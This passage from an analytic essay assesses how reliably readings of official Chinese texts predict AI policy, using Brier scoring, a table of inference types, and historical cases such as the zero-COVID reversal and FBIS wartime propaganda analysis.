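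The forecasts don't contradict each other either. Singer predicted that rules would appear, whereas Wagner and Zhou asked whether the speech would make them appear sooner. To answer the second question, an analyst would compare the agencies' work plans from before 25 April 2025 with the measures they later issued, looking for any that came out early or weren't in the plans. Even these might have another cause, such as the spread of DeepSeek's models.

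Probabilities would have made the comparison fairer. Suppose one forecaster had given an 80 per cent chance that a new binding rule on AI safety would appear within a year, and another had given 50 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster would have scored 0.04 if the rule had appeared and 0.64 if it had not. The second would have scored 0.25 either way. One result proves little, but 30 or 40 would start to show whose readings of Chinese texts are reliable.

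### Accuracy by kind of inference

CIA's *Inferences Based on Soviet Propaganda* explains that analysts distinguished inferences about the leaders' thinking from inferences about the propaganda's effect on listeners. For Chinese AI policy, inferences about the leaders' thinking need to be divided further, because some kinds have been much more accurate than others. The ratings here are rough judgements based on a small number of cases.

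| What the analyst infers | Record | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities | Good | Extending an endorsement to something related, such as bitcoin |
| Official action within a year or two | Mixed | Getting the form or the date wrong |
| Whether a threat is serious | Fairly good for authoritative, specific warnings | Treating successful deterrence as a bluff |
| Leaders' private beliefs | Very few tests | Assuming that they have made up their minds |
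| When a technology will arrive | Poor, with exceptions such as the V-weapons | Reading a target as a forecast |

Inferences about near-term action have failed even when the texts were authoritative and clear. Over three days in October 2022, People's Daily published commentaries defending China's zero-COVID policy as sustainable and necessary. On 10 November the Politburo Standing Committee promised to keep to the policy without wavering. The government began to loosen the rules the next day, and on 7 December it abandoned most of them. Until then, the texts had been a reliable guide to the policy for more than two years. The leaders may not have known in October that they would change course, in which case no reading of the texts could have revealed the change.

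A new phrase was a much better guide in December 2020, when the Politburo called for preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital" (防止资本无序扩张). Regulators opened an investigation into Alibaba less than two weeks later and fined it 18.2 billion yuan the following April. But regulators had already halted Ant's stock market listing in November, so the phrase was most useful for judging how far a campaign would go once it had started. The CIA review of George's book similarly stresses that it can be valuable to assess an opponent's objectives after a major action has begun.

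Official target dates are poor forecasts of technology because drafters choose them to make people work harder. The Made in China 2025 programme had a well-known target for the country to meet 70 per cent of its own demand for chips by 2025, but most estimates put the share it achieved well below half. The 2017 AI plan set its target too low. It aimed for a core AI industry of 400 billion yuan in 2025, and official estimates were already far above that in 2024. If Beijing published a target date for AGI, that would be important evidence that the leaders took AGI seriously, but the date might be a poor guide to when they expected it.

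### Famous successes and missing answers

The cases people remember make the method look more accurate than it is. The American monitoring unit published its first analytic report on 6 December 1941. According to Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*, the report described Radio Tokyo as increasingly hostile and noted that, unlike in earlier periods of tension, Tokyo was making no appeals for peace. The report is remembered because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. Its comparison with earlier broadcasts was sound, but the report as Mercado quotes it did not predict an attack.

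Mercado also quotes letters of thanks from senior officials, including the secretary of war. The letters are good evidence that readers found the unit's work useful, but they do little to show that its inferences were right. Most of the officials wrote before anyone could check the inferences, and several were grateful mainly for the translations.

Terrazas cites internal assessments which concluded, in hindsight, that propaganda analysis would have predicted the Soviet bloc's break with Yugoslavia several weeks in advance, and perhaps the Berlin blockade. The assessors already knew which passages mattered. An analyst at the time would have had to pick them out from thousands of others, many of which pointed to crises that never came. A fairer test would give the same broadcasts to someone who didn't know the outcome, mixed with broadcasts from periods when nothing happened.

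Claims about China's views on AGI are open to the same error. If a Chinese laboratory builds AGI in 2030, people will call the Politburo's sentence of April 2023 an early sign of intent. If China never comes close, they will cite AI Plus as proof that its leaders only ever wanted applications. Neither outcome would show what the leaders believed when they approved those texts, because a government can reach AGI without having expected to, or expect to and fail.

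The kind of evidence that settled such questions for Germany is unlikely to appear soon for China. George could use German files little more than a decade after the war because Germany had been defeated. Historians learned that Mao had hesitated over Korea only when Russian archives opened in the 1990s, more than 40 years later. With a similar delay, the discussions behind the April 2025 study session would become public in the late 2060s. Leaked texts and speeches published after a delay can provide some evidence sooner, but none known so far gives the leadership's view of when AGI will arrive.

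Analysts can build a track record by predicting outcomes that can be checked, such as whether the State Council will submit an AI law by a given date or whether the next Five-Year Plan will keep the clause on general AI. A good record would show that an analyst understands how Chinese policy is made. It would be weaker evidence that the analyst is right about what Xi expects from AI, because someone can learn to predict official documents without knowing what any leader thinks. Even a complete archive might not show when Xi expects AGI to arrive, since he may never have formed a view.
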